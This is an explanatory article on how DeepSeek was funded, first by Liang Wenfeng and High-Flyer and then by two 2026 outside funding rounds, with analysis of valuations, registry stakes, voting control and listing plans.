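# DeepSeek's move from High-Flyer's money to outside investors in 2026

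## How High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek until 2026

DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It sells access to them cheaply and also lets anyone download them. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had made his money in automated stock trading, founded DeepSeek in July 2023 and still runs it. For almost three years, he and High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded in 2015, paid for it without outside investors. In June 2026, DeepSeek closed its first sale of shares to outside investors, for about 51 billion yuan (some $7.5 billion). By November, it had made a second sale, for about 105.5 billion yuan.

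A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer someone. Both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The chips are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Developers send requests to a model through an interface called an API and pay for each token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. A company that releases open weights publishes the trained numbers so that other people can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it.

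Two releases made DeepSeek famous. The company reported that V3, released in December 2024, cost $5.576 million to train. *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025), a company profile by the security research firm Exovera, breaks this down as 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came out with open weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day as investors began to doubt that AI needed all the hardware they were paying for, according to Ma's *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (2025). A hedge fund can easily afford $5.576 million, but that figure excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. High-Flyer's main contribution was to supply the machines and people behind the final run, which cost far more.

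### What High-Flyer earned

High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, in which programs rather than people decide what to buy and sell. In a 2019 speech to investors, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Liang said that the portfolio manager at such a firm is essentially a cluster of servers. The money in the funds belongs to clients. The firm earns fees, usually a management fee (a fixed percentage of the assets each year, regardless of performance) and a performance fee (a share of the gains). What remains after salaries, computers and tax belongs to the firm's owners, who can spend it on research unrelated to the stock market.

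In the same speech, Liang estimated that catching up with AQR, a large American quant firm, in one branch of the business would take more than 1 billion yuan a year in team costs, and that a fund managing 100 billion yuan could justify it. A 1% management fee on 100 billion yuan is 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer reached or nearly reached that size within two years. Bloomberg's *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund* puts its assets above 90 billion yuan in 2021, while *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for the Chinese business outlet Waves, gives more than 100 billion.

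In December 2021, after record losses at some funds, High-Flyer apologised to its investors and stopped taking new money. Three months later, its marketing head advised clients who disliked volatility to withdraw, which fund managers rarely do. Bloomberg reported that the firm managed around 60 billion yuan by January 2025.

High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, second among Chinese quant firms of its size, and the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund company, told Bloomberg that High-Flyer could have earned more than $700 million in revenue that year, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% performance fee.

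The $700 million is one outsider's estimate, and it could change a lot under different assumptions. If 70 billion yuan is the year-end figure and clients neither added nor withdrew money, the funds started at about 45 billion and gained about 25 billion. A fifth of the gain is 5 billion yuan, and the management fee adds roughly half a billion, for a total of about $800 million. If the calculation starts from the 60 billion yuan of the previous January, the same formula gives over 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. The total would be lower if some of the money in the funds belongs to Liang and his partners, since they would be paying fees to themselves. These figures are also revenue, not profit. The technology blog Interconnected describes the $700 million as profit, on a return of 53%, but Bloomberg's version is safer because it names the man who made the estimate and gives his assumptions.

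### From graphics cards to a company

High-Flyer was buying chips long before DeepSeek existed. Liang told Yu that the firm went from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Its first big cluster, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. Firefly II, which High-Flyer began building in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone and that the rest came from curiosity. He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people at home who want to play.

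One business partner, whom Ma quotes from the *Financial Times*, remembered Liang talking about a 10,000-chip cluster without being able to explain what it was for. The timing turned out to be very good, because High-Flyer bought the chips before the United States restricted their export to China, and in the year when its assets, and so its fee base, were near their peak. Liang put electricity and maintenance at only about 1% of the hardware's cost per year. DeepSeek started when the fund had less money coming in, but it could use the machines High-Flyer already owned.

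High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek in May. The company was registered on 17 July. DeepSeek could not hire fast enough at first, so High-Flyer lent it staff. Yu estimated at the time that entering the field cost 50 million yuan, plus about 10 million for each training run. However, a question put to Liang in the interview itself was based on an entry price of $300 million. He did not dispute the figure, and answered that computing power and a team of engineers already amounted to half the stake.

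In a leaked transcript of his talk to investors in May 2026, Liang gives a different account, saying that the founders had neither much money nor many chips. The Chinese investor site Gelonghui posted the transcript with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. This account is hard to reconcile with Yu's 2023 article, which cites a count of no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs, High-Flyer among them. Liang may well have felt poor compared with ByteDance or OpenAI. He was also arguing that ordinary people with few resources had done something extraordinary, and mentioning a billion-yuan cluster would have weakened that argument.

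### Who owned DeepSeek, and whose money it spent

High-Flyer is not among DeepSeek's shareholders in the registry data that Exovera compiled in January 2025, though news reports often call it DeepSeek's parent or owner. The two shareholders were Liang, who held 1% directly, and Ningbo Cheng'en, a limited partnership that held the other 99%. In a limited partnership, a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money without managing it. Liang owned 50.1% of Cheng'en himself, and nearly all the rest belonged to a second partnership, Ningbo Chengxin, which he shared with colleagues from High-Flyer such as Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe. If Liang's share of Chengxin was the 68% in Exovera's table, he owned about 84.3% of DeepSeek, directly and through the two partnerships.

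Barboza (2025), in *The Essential Database of Chinese Companies*, also used corporate filings and found the same 84%, along with an 85% stake for Liang in High-Flyer and private rather than state capital behind DeepSeek. The two were sister companies with nearly the same owners. GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* correctly describes Liang as controlling DeepSeek, but wrongly says he did so through his hedge fund.

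These stakes held until April 2026, when Liang paid another 5 million yuan into the company and his direct holding rose from 1% to 34%, according to registry data Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. The payment was trivial as funding, at well under $1 million. Liu gives Liang's effective stake after the payment as 84.3%, but it should have risen to about 89.5% if nothing else had changed. Either the database had not been updated, or interests inside Cheng'en had shifted at the same time.

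The registry shows little about how the lab paid its bills. DeepSeek's paid-in registered capital was 10 million yuan, about the price of one training run by Yu's estimate. Shareholders can contribute more than the registered amount, so Liang could have put in more, but most of the support must have come in some form other than registered capital.

DeepSeek was self-funded in the sense that, until June 2026, nobody outside Liang's circle at High-Flyer had bought shares in it. Its money came from Liang, businesses he controlled and its own customers. The term usually means that a start-up lives on its sales, but it does not mean that here. High-Flyer's clients contributed only through their fees.

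Accounts differ on which of these sources funded DeepSeek. The research vendor Sacra credits High-Flyer exclusively. The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* attributes the funding to the fund's balance sheet, Liu attributes it to the fund's profits, and Interconnected reports that Liang paid for the lab himself. Liang himself said in 2023 that High-Flyer was "one of our funders" and had an adequate research budget. He added that the fund gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of that if necessary.

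The difference between High-Flyer's money and Liang's matters because other people owned about 15% of High-Flyer, on Barboza's figures, so whatever the fund spent directly on DeepSeek was partly theirs. Profits that High-Flyer first paid out to Liang were his to invest as he liked. It was unclear how rich that made him. In January 2025 Bloomberg cited an estimate of $71 million for his stake in High-Flyer, which assumed that he owned 51% and implied that the whole firm was worth about $140 million. That looks far too low for a business that may have taken in $700 million in fees the following year, and it is far below the 20 billion yuan that Liang committed to DeepSeek's first share sale in 2026.

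DeepSeek's own revenue contributed the least. When Yu interviewed Liang again in July 2024, the article described DeepSeek as profitable, and Liang said that its API prices left a small margin above cost. That can only refer to the cost of serving customers. According to the transcript on Gelonghui, he told investors two years later that DeepSeek would need about $1 billion in revenue to cover research and all its other costs. The shortfall was still being covered in May 2026, but it is unknown how much came from High-Flyer's accounts and how much from Liang's.

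### Why Liang did without investors

In 2023, investors were at least as reluctant to fund DeepSeek as Liang was to take their money. Liang told Yu in that year's interview that DeepSeek was talking to possible funders and that many venture capitalists had doubts about paying for research. A venture fund has to return money to its own backers, so it needs an exit (a sale or a stock-market listing) within some number of years, and it wants products early. Liang was not offering an exit or early products. He said basic research gives a very low return on investment and that he could not have found a commercial justification for it if he had tried. He concluded that a lab that put research first would have a hard time raising venture capital.

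By July 2024 he sounded more settled. He told Yu that he had no short-term financing plans because money had never been the problem; the bans on shipping advanced chips to China were. He also argued that more investment does not produce more innovation, since otherwise the big companies would already have all of it. Waves counted seven large-model start-ups in China then, and DeepSeek was the only one that had not raised capital. Having a rich hedge fund behind him made this view of money easier to hold, but he was right that more money would not get DeepSeek the chips that export rules kept out of China.

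After R1, investors came to Liang with offers. The evidence for this period is thinner than for the earlier years because it comes from a single *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2025, which relied on unnamed sources and was summarised by other outlets. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money*, Liang turned down proposals to make money quickly from DeepSeek's models because he feared outside influence over the company's decisions. He was also wary of investors with government links, since a visible connection to Beijing could make it harder to win users abroad. Quartz's *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now* adds that the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba had shown interest, and that DeepSeek had an offer of a low-interest loan. In GZERO Media's reading, Liang worried that outside money might change DeepSeek's practice of giving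 its models away.

The transcript on Gelonghui gives the anonymous sources some support on one point. In it, Liang says that when users flooded in after R1, DeepSeek tried to serve them well but did not try to keep them or make money from them. Both sources are weak, even though they agree, but the behaviour they describe also fits what Liang had said on the record in 2023 and 2024. As late as May 2026, Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, still described him as controlling nearly the entire company and having spent years refusing outside money.

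### What the arrangement allowed, and where it ran short

Because DeepSeek was self-funded, it had no investors who needed their money back by a set date, and it could give projects as much time as they needed. The best example is multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that keeps track of earlier text. It began as one young researcher's idea, Liang told Yu, and a team then spent months getting it to work. According to the article, it uses 5 to 13% as much memory as the usual design. That saving helped DeepSeek price its May 2024 model, V2, at 1 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their own prices soon afterwards. Liang also kept the company out of consumer applications, which the other Chinese start-ups were building alongside their models.

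It is less clear whether outside shareholders would have stopped any of this. A founder with 84% of a company can outvote any minority investor. But outside investors would have been entitled to ask when the revenue would come, and their contracts might have let them sell or force a decision. DeepSeek had no such investors to answer to. It also had unusually good researchers and an early stock of chips, and the effect of its ownership on its results can't be separated from the effects of those advantages.

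This arrangement was risky because it depended on one stock-trading firm. High-Flyer earns no performance fee in a bad year, and a 1% fee on 70 billion yuan under management brings in 700 million yuan, about a seventh of Li's estimate for 2025. The firm had already been through the slump that began in 2021. It could evidently also lose money just when investors were turning away from AI. During a worldwide selloff in AI-chip shares in July 2026, only one of its nine products avoided a loss, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*, though Chinese quant funds had broadly recovered by August.

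The sums involved had also become too large for High-Flyer. Channelchek points out that the first share sale, at 51 billion yuan, was worth more than half of the 80 billion yuan High-Flyer managed by then. But that 80 billion is its clients' money. High-Flyer would need about ten years of fees to raise 51 billion yuan, even at Li's revenue figure for 2025, which was an exceptional year. Even DeepSeek's running costs had become hard for High-Flyer to cover. If DeepSeek needed about $1 billion a year to break even, as the transcript has it, a repeat of 2025 might just have paid for it, but an ordinary year would not.

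Relying on High-Flyer's money also left DeepSeek's shares without a market price, because no outsider had ever bought one. This mattered little while the staff was small and happy to do research. Liang could promise an employee part of the company, but neither of them could say what it was worth, whereas a rival's salary offer was a definite sum. According to Liu's summary of anonymous reports in *The Information*, once DeepSeek began talking to investors in April 2026, its target valuation rose from $10 billion to more than $20 billion in about a week, which suggests how little basis anyone had for valuing the company.

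## The two funding rounds of 2026

### From $300 million to 51 billion yuan

Liang's change of mind became public on 17 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told The Information, an American technology news site, that DeepSeek was negotiating to sell at least $300 million in shares at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Investors would have received about 3% of the company. High-Flyer may have earned more than twice that $300 million in fees the year before, so the sale would have set a price for DeepSeek's shares but added little to its budget.

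Both the valuation and the amount to be raised soon grew. The valuation DeepSeek sought passed $20 billion within about a week. According to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), a chronology from a Chinese technology newsletter, investors signed at the end of May, and the valuation at the June closing was above $50 billion. Most of the rise therefore seems to have happened in about five weeks. On 4 June, TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) put the expected amount raised at around 50 billion yuan, more than 20 times the sum in the April reports.

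According to 动察Beating, Liang invited most of the investors himself, and people he did not know had trouble reaching him. One would-be investor paid 5 million yuan to a go-between who promised a meeting, travelled to Hangzhou three times without getting one, and eventually got the money back. A state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest reached only a company email address. These stories are anonymous and may be exaggerated, since people like to tell such stories about sought-after deals. If even half of this is right, DeepSeek had more buyers than it needed at $50 billion and could probably have charged more.

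The round closed on 16 June. Chinese accounts converged on a total of about 51 billion yuan, with about 20 billion from Liang, the largest investor, and about 31 billion from outsiders. Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat, put in about 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund together put in about 5 billion. The internet companies NetEase and JD.com and the investment firms IDG Capital and Monolith invested about 3 billion each. Two smaller firms, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang, invested about 1.5 billion each, and a state fund for the AI industry invested just under 1 billion.

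These sums come from people close to the deal, but the company register supports them. All the outside investors except the state fund bought their stakes through Hangzhou Chengli, a holding partnership that Liang controls. Ao Jin (2026) looked up the partnership's owners in mid-July for *DeepSeek首轮融资落地*. Tencent had just over 33%, CATL and its affiliate about 16.7%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG about 10% each. If the partnership took in 30 billion yuan, those shares come to about 10 billion, 5 billion and 3 billion each, which matches what the press had reported a month earlier. But the register does not record what anyone paid for DeepSeek's shares, so the total still depends on the press reports.

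### What the first round said about DeepSeek's value

A pre-money valuation is what buyer and seller agree a company is worth before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money, and an investor's stake is the amount invested divided by the post-money valuation. Someone who puts 10 million yuan into a company with a pre-money valuation of 90 million therefore owns 10% of it. Dividing by the pre-money valuation would wrongly give 11%. It hardly matters if a journalist confuses the two valuations in a small round, but in DeepSeek's first round they differed by tens of billions of yuan.

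Published valuations of that round differ. 动察Beating gives 350 billion yuan pre-money, which rises to 367.5 billion with a new 5% pool of employee options (rights for staff to buy shares at a set price) worth 17.5 billion, and close to 400 billion post-money. 智通财经's *新股消息* (2026) gives just over 350 billion post-money, which would fit a pre-money valuation of 300 billion plus the 51 billion raised. Yicai's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026) puts it closer to 330 billion.

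The register is better evidence than any of these. Each owner's stake here equals its share of the registered capital, which rose in July from 15 million yuan to 16.4475 million. Ao found that the partnership held 8.52% afterwards and the state fund 0.28%. Outsiders had therefore bought 8.8% of DeepSeek for about 31 billion yuan, which implies a post-money valuation of about 352 billion yuan, or about $52 billion. At a valuation of 400 billion yuan, the same money would have bought only 7.7%.

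This calculation still relies on press reports for the 31 billion. But for the 400 billion figure to be right, outsiders would have had to pay about 35 billion, and no list of investors adds up to that. The lower figure also fits The Information's report in June of a valuation above $50 billion. Perhaps 350 billion was the post-money valuation, and somebody relabelled it as pre-money before adding the options. Adding 5% to 350 billion gives exactly 367.5 billion.

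It is less clear what Liang received for his 20 billion yuan. The partnership and the state fund account for the whole increase in registered capital in July, and Liang's direct stake fell from 34% to about 31%, as it would if he had received no new shares. He may have put the money in without taking shares, which would have made little difference to his ownership because he already owned nearly all of the company. Or the deal may have included the shares he had bought for 5 million yuan in April. In either case, DeepSeek sold outsiders much less than the headline figure of 51 billion yuan in shares.

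### The leaked transcript and the July suspension

DeepSeek was seeking money again within a month. On 14 July The Information, citing three people, reported a second round of 50 billion yuan. Bloomberg's sources described a lower target of at least 10 billion yuan, which could rise if more investors signed, and a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The two accounts are compatible if 10 billion was the minimum and 50 billion was the amount DeepSeek hoped to raise.

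Liang spoke online to the first-round investors for four hours, reportedly on 20 May. In the week before 25 July, a PDF that purported to be the transcript spread on the Chinese internet, and the press reported its most sensitive passages, on DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States.

Several versions are circulating. Gelonghui posted one in Chinese. The Low Down, the newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, published an English one with thirteen selected questions and answers, which can only be a fraction of a four-hour meeting. Its introduction describes the source as a PDF, but its disclaimer mentions an unofficial recording. A PDF would be harder to authenticate, since anyone could have typed or altered it, while people who know Liang's voice could check a recording.

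At least one passage looks garbled. In The Low Down's version, an investor asks about a coding agent catching up to the "MILES/office level", and Liang's answer treats "office" as a fairly certain target and "MIS" as only a goal. An editor's note explains Miles as DeepSeek's own training software, but DeepSeek would not need to catch up with its own software. The speakers more likely meant Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic, and a person or program transcribing the audio misheard the names. If so, the error is some evidence that the text comes from a real recording, because a forger would probably have spelled the names correctly. It is also a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any sentence, or on a figure that appears nowhere else.

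The transcript is still unconfirmed. Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li wrote, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer their questions. The meeting itself is better documented. The Low Down had written about it before the leak, and Bloomberg had separately reported that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models.

On 25 July Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had suspended the second round. It had told some prospective investors verbally that the signing they expected within days was off for now. The reporters' unnamed sources attributed this partly to Liang's frustration at seeing his comments reported online, and named no other causes. His frustration suggests the transcript is at least close to something he said, although a distorted version might have annoyed him just as much.

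After a short pause, the talks had reopened by 5 August, with a target of 50 billion yuan and a valuation of about 500 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026). The leak had not lowered the valuation, but some investors may have lost their place because of it, since 动察Beating reports that several institutions from the July talks never heard that the round had restarted.

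### How the second round reached 105.5 billion yuan

The second round then grew, but its price did not change. 动察Beating reported commitments of at least 80 billion yuan by 6 October and a final list of investors a week later. On 22 October, Bloomberg and The Information both reported that the round was complete, at about 100 billion yuan. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), published the same day, however, cited a Chinese report that the parties could finalise the deal in the coming days. DeepSeek would not comment.

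Eight days later The Information published a fuller account. According to a retelling by the technology site 智东西, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors and had doubled its target midway, partly because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive. State investors supplied a much larger share than in June.

A second holding partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, appeared in DeepSeek's company registration on 17 November, and the press found the change two days later. The partnership now owned 17.265% of DeepSeek (钛媒体, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, 2026). Like the first partnership, it gives investors a share of DeepSeek's value but no vote. Yang Xiaoxiao's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) lists the percentages held by its 31 new partners.

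Those percentages make it possible to estimate what each investor paid. Tencent reportedly put in 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653% of the partnership, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion yuan in total. The table applies each percentage to that total.

| Investor in the second partnership | Share of the partnership | Implied sum (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 10 |
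| CATL, through three funds | 9.57% | 10 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8 |
| Monolith | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life, an insurer | 4.78% | 5 |
| Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley and Shixiang | 3.35% each | 3.5 each |
| IDG Capital | 3.32% | 3.5 |
| Shixi Capital, a chip investor | just over 3.3% | 3.5 |
| China Telecom, Meituan, Midea, vivo, Gaorong and Legend Capital | 2.87% each | 3 each |
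| Luxshare, an electronics manufacturer | 2.77% | 2.9 |
| NetEase | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| Fund linked to SMIC, a chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| Eight smaller investors, among them Geely, GigaDevice and Xiaohongshu | 0.48% to 1.43% each | 0.5 to 1.5 each |

The state AI fund is missing from the table because it invested in DeepSeek directly. It reportedly paid another 1 billion yuan, bringing the total to 105.5 billion. JD.com is the only outside investor from June who is not on the new list. Yang's source close to the deal said first-round investors got priority. Tencent invested the same amount as before, CATL doubled its investment, and Monolith went from 3 billion to 7.5 billion.

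The estimates agree with a public disclosure that doesn't rely on unnamed sources. Perfect World, a listed games company required to keep its shareholders informed, had put money into the funds through which Monolith and Shixiang invested. On 22 October it announced that the Monolith fund had raised 7.52 billion yuan and the Shixiang fund 3.65 billion, as 动察Beating noted. The register implies that the funds paid 7.5 billion and 3.5 billion, leaving a little in each, perhaps for fees. 动察Beating had earlier expected about 5 billion from Shixi, but Shixi's registered share implies about 3.5 billion.

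The list of 31 partners also understates how many companies have money in DeepSeek. Yang counted thirteen listed companies behind the Monolith fund alone, including the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin. DeepSeek vetted the people behind such funds and rejected some. One person familiar with the talks told Yang that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told the terms were not negotiable.

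### Whether 615.5 billion yuan is the right valuation

Most reports put DeepSeek's second-round post-money valuation at 615.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) repeats the figure, about $92 billion, and calls the deal the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI company. If the valuation is right, the new investors bought 105.5 ÷ 615.5, or 17.1%, of DeepSeek. At first sight, that closely matches the 17.265% in the register.

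The match is weaker than it looks, because the 17.265% covers only the partnership's stake, not the state fund's new shares. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 16.4475 million yuan to 19.9187 million, so the new shares together make up 17.4% of the company. Dividing 105.5 billion yuan by 17.4% gives a valuation of about 605.5 billion yuan post-money, or 500 billion pre-money, the same pre-money figure that 动察Beating and others had reported since August.

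The reported 615.5 billion is therefore probably 10 billion too high. Someone may have added 105.5 to 500 incorrectly and other outlets copied the mistake, or the figure may include something that is not on the register, such as employee options. The gap is under 2%, too small to matter here. Otherwise, the sums in the press match the percentages in the register to within a rounding error, so the total of 105.5 billion is well supported even though DeepSeek has never published it.

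The register also shows that the price outsiders paid for each yuan of registered capital rose 42% between the rounds, from about 21,400 yuan to about 30,400. First-round investors therefore had a 42% gain on paper by the time the second deal appeared in the register, five months after the first closed. Over the two rounds, outsiders put in about 136.5 billion yuan and Liang about 20 billion.

### The planned stock-market listing

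DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public before the second round had properly begun. In mid-July, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* cited foreign press reports that the company was talking to accountants and banks and wanted its financial statements ready by the end of December. It would then apply to list in late 2026 or early 2027 and go public during 2027.

On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a large state-backed investment bank, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. CITIC was already examining DeepSeek's books, according to a financial portal's summary of the Reuters story (金融界, *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调*, 2026). The two companies had not yet signed a formal tutoring agreement, under which a Chinese securities firm coaches a company before it applies to list. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*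 (郑, 2026) reports that a source later confirmed CITIC's role to a Chinese business newspaper. CITIC also became one of DeepSeek's larger outside shareholders in the second round, so the bank preparing the listing stands to gain from a high share price.

DeepSeek also hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, in September. Yan had been a partner in the venture arm of Hillhouse, a large Asian investment firm, and had backed ByteDance and two Chinese model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax. 动察Beating reports that Yan is responsible for closing the second round and preparing the listing.

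In November Yicai still reported that DeepSeek planned to submit the application by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. No prospectus appears to have been published by early December, and it is unclear whether DeepSeek and CITIC have signed the tutoring agreement. Under Chinese rules, anyone who buys shares in the twelve months before an application must keep them for three years, so 动察Beating expects that second-round investors could not sell before 2029.

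Liang had told the first-round investors that he did not start DeepSeek in order to list it, according to the same newsletter. But in The Low Down's version of the transcript, when an investor asks how he will balance research against future public shareholders, Liang does not dispute that DeepSeek will have them. He answers that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could concentrate on selling access to its models, and that this business alone could support a listed company.

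## How investors' money was separated from control

Outside investors paid about 136.5 billion yuan for just under a quarter of DeepSeek, and only one of them got a vote. A share normally carries a claim on the company's profits, a vote at shareholders' meetings and the right to sell it. Most of DeepSeek's investors received the claim on profits but no vote, and those who bought in the first round have to wait five years to sell.

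The Information reported these terms on 16 June 2026. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. The company register supports the part about votes, because it shows who runs the partnerships that hold the shares. It does not record lock-ups, so the five-year term rests on unnamed sources.

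### What happens to an investor's money

Most investors are limited partners in one of the two holding partnerships, Hangzhou Chengli for the first round and Hangzhou Chengyan for the second. DeepSeek's shareholder register lists the partnerships rather than the investors behind them. Both partnerships have the same general partner, the consulting company Hangzhou Chengce, and Liang owns 99% of it, as Yicai found in the register. Liang's company therefore casts the votes on the DeepSeek shares bought with these investors' money.

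Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan in the second round. This bought 9.5653% of Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, giving Tencent an indirect stake of 1.65% in DeepSeek. Tencent also owns about a third of Chengli, whose own stake in DeepSeek shrank to about 7% when the second round created new shares. That adds about 2.3%, for a total of roughly 4%, which makes Tencent the largest outside owner of DeepSeek, although it has no vote.

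Liang's company, Chengce, put almost nothing into Chengyan. Before the investors joined, the partnership had registered contributions of 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce's share was 83.33%, or 5,000 yuan (about $750). The total then rose to 3.439 billion yuan and Chengce's share fell to 0.0001%, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Since 5,000 yuan is about 0.00015% of the new total, Chengce seems to have added no money. Liang, who had supplied the other 1,000 yuan, left the partnership at the same time. Chengce kept its power as general partner, because that power comes from the position and doesn't depend on how much the partner contributes.

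The stake cost about 104.5 billion yuan; the 3.439 billion is only the registered amount. Excluding Chengce's 5,000 yuan, the contributions are exactly 1,000 times Chengyan's registered capital in DeepSeek, a round ratio probably chosen for convenience. Tencent's registered contribution is only about 329 million yuan.

According to Yang, certain industrial companies could join the holding partnership only through a fund run by an investment firm. Perfect World invested through Monolith's fund, whose backers share a stake of about 1.2% in DeepSeek. The first round also had intermediate layers. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* reports, from fund documents, that about 100 institutions and individuals took part through some ten vehicles, among them entities linked to the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring. Each layer can add fees and taxes, and Yang reports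 that some would-be investors decided to wait after calculating these costs.

### The lock-up and the other terms

If the five-year lock-up runs from the June closing, first-round investors cannot sell until mid-2031. DeepSeek plans to list in 2027, so its shares could trade publicly for four years before these investors can sell. The lock-up also prevents them from selling in response to decisions they oppose, which is the usual remedy for investors without a vote. It is unclear whether the lock-up also covers the second round.

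TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) reports that first-round investors got preferential access to financial information and priority in later rounds. DeepSeek seems to have given them that priority in the second round. The information rights are harder to judge, because Yang reports that participants in the second round could get relatively little material about DeepSeek. Both reports may be right if Yang's sources meant what buyers saw before they paid and TMTPost meant the accounts they would receive afterwards.

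The partnership structure also affects what investors can demand to see. Chinese company law gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's accounts, but the shareholder here is the partnership. A limited partner can inspect the partnership's books, which may show little beyond a stake in DeepSeek. Any further access depends on what Liang agreed to in the contract.

A person familiar with the first round told TMTPost that Liang's team required proof of who was backing every participating fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown owners. According to Yang, several fund managers wanted to bring one backer into the second round, but DeepSeek rejected that backer after receiving the name on a list.

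Liang had good reasons to check who was investing through funds. The United States has banned its investors from backing Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and in April 2026 Beijing told several Chinese AI companies not to take American money without clearance, as Lazarus reported. Foreign money hidden inside a Chinese fund could have caused trouble with both governments. A rival could also have used a fund to buy in unnoticed. Liang's demand that investors not recruit his staff would have been hard to enforce if he did not know who they were.

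Investors had little room to bargain over any of this. By June, the price had risen about fivefold from DeepSeek's first valuation of $10 billion, and investors still accepted Liang's rules, so he did not need a discount to get his terms. In April, GMT Eight's *DeepSeek’s $10 Billion Valuation Financing Rumor And Four Layers Of Logical Judgment* (2026) had suggested that DeepSeek set the first valuation low on purpose so that Liang could choose buyers who would accept his rules.

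### How much of DeepSeek Liang still owns

Published figures for Liang's stake before the first round differ. Tech Buzz China gives him 84% of the economic interest and all the votes, and mentions an earlier report that put his combined control at 89.5%. The 84% figure most likely predates Liang's payment of 5 million yuan in April, because GMT Eight had published 84.29% a week before Liu reported the payment. After the payment, Liang held 34% directly and about 84.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en, the older partnership, which owned the other 66%, so his combined stake was 89.5%.

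The November figures suggest that 89.5% was the right figure for Liang's stake in May. His direct and indirect stake after the second round was about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The two rounds increased DeepSeek's registered capital from 15 million yuan to 19.919 million, and Liang does not appear to have received any of the new shares. If he received none, a starting stake of 89.53% would have fallen to 67.42% (89.53% × 15 ÷ 19.919), while 84.29% would have fallen to 63.5%. The reported 67.42% is also a calculation rather than an entry in the register, so it is not independent proof.

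The table follows the stakes through each change. Liang's colleagues from High-Flyer own whatever is left over.

| Stage in 2026 | Registered capital (million yuan) | Liang's direct stake | Liang's total stake | Outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April payment | 10 | 1% | 84.3% | 0% |
| After the April payment | 15 | 34% | 89.5% | 0% |
| After the first round | 16.45 | 31.0% | 81.6% | 8.8% |
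| After the second round | 19.92 | 25.6% | 67.4% | 24.7% |

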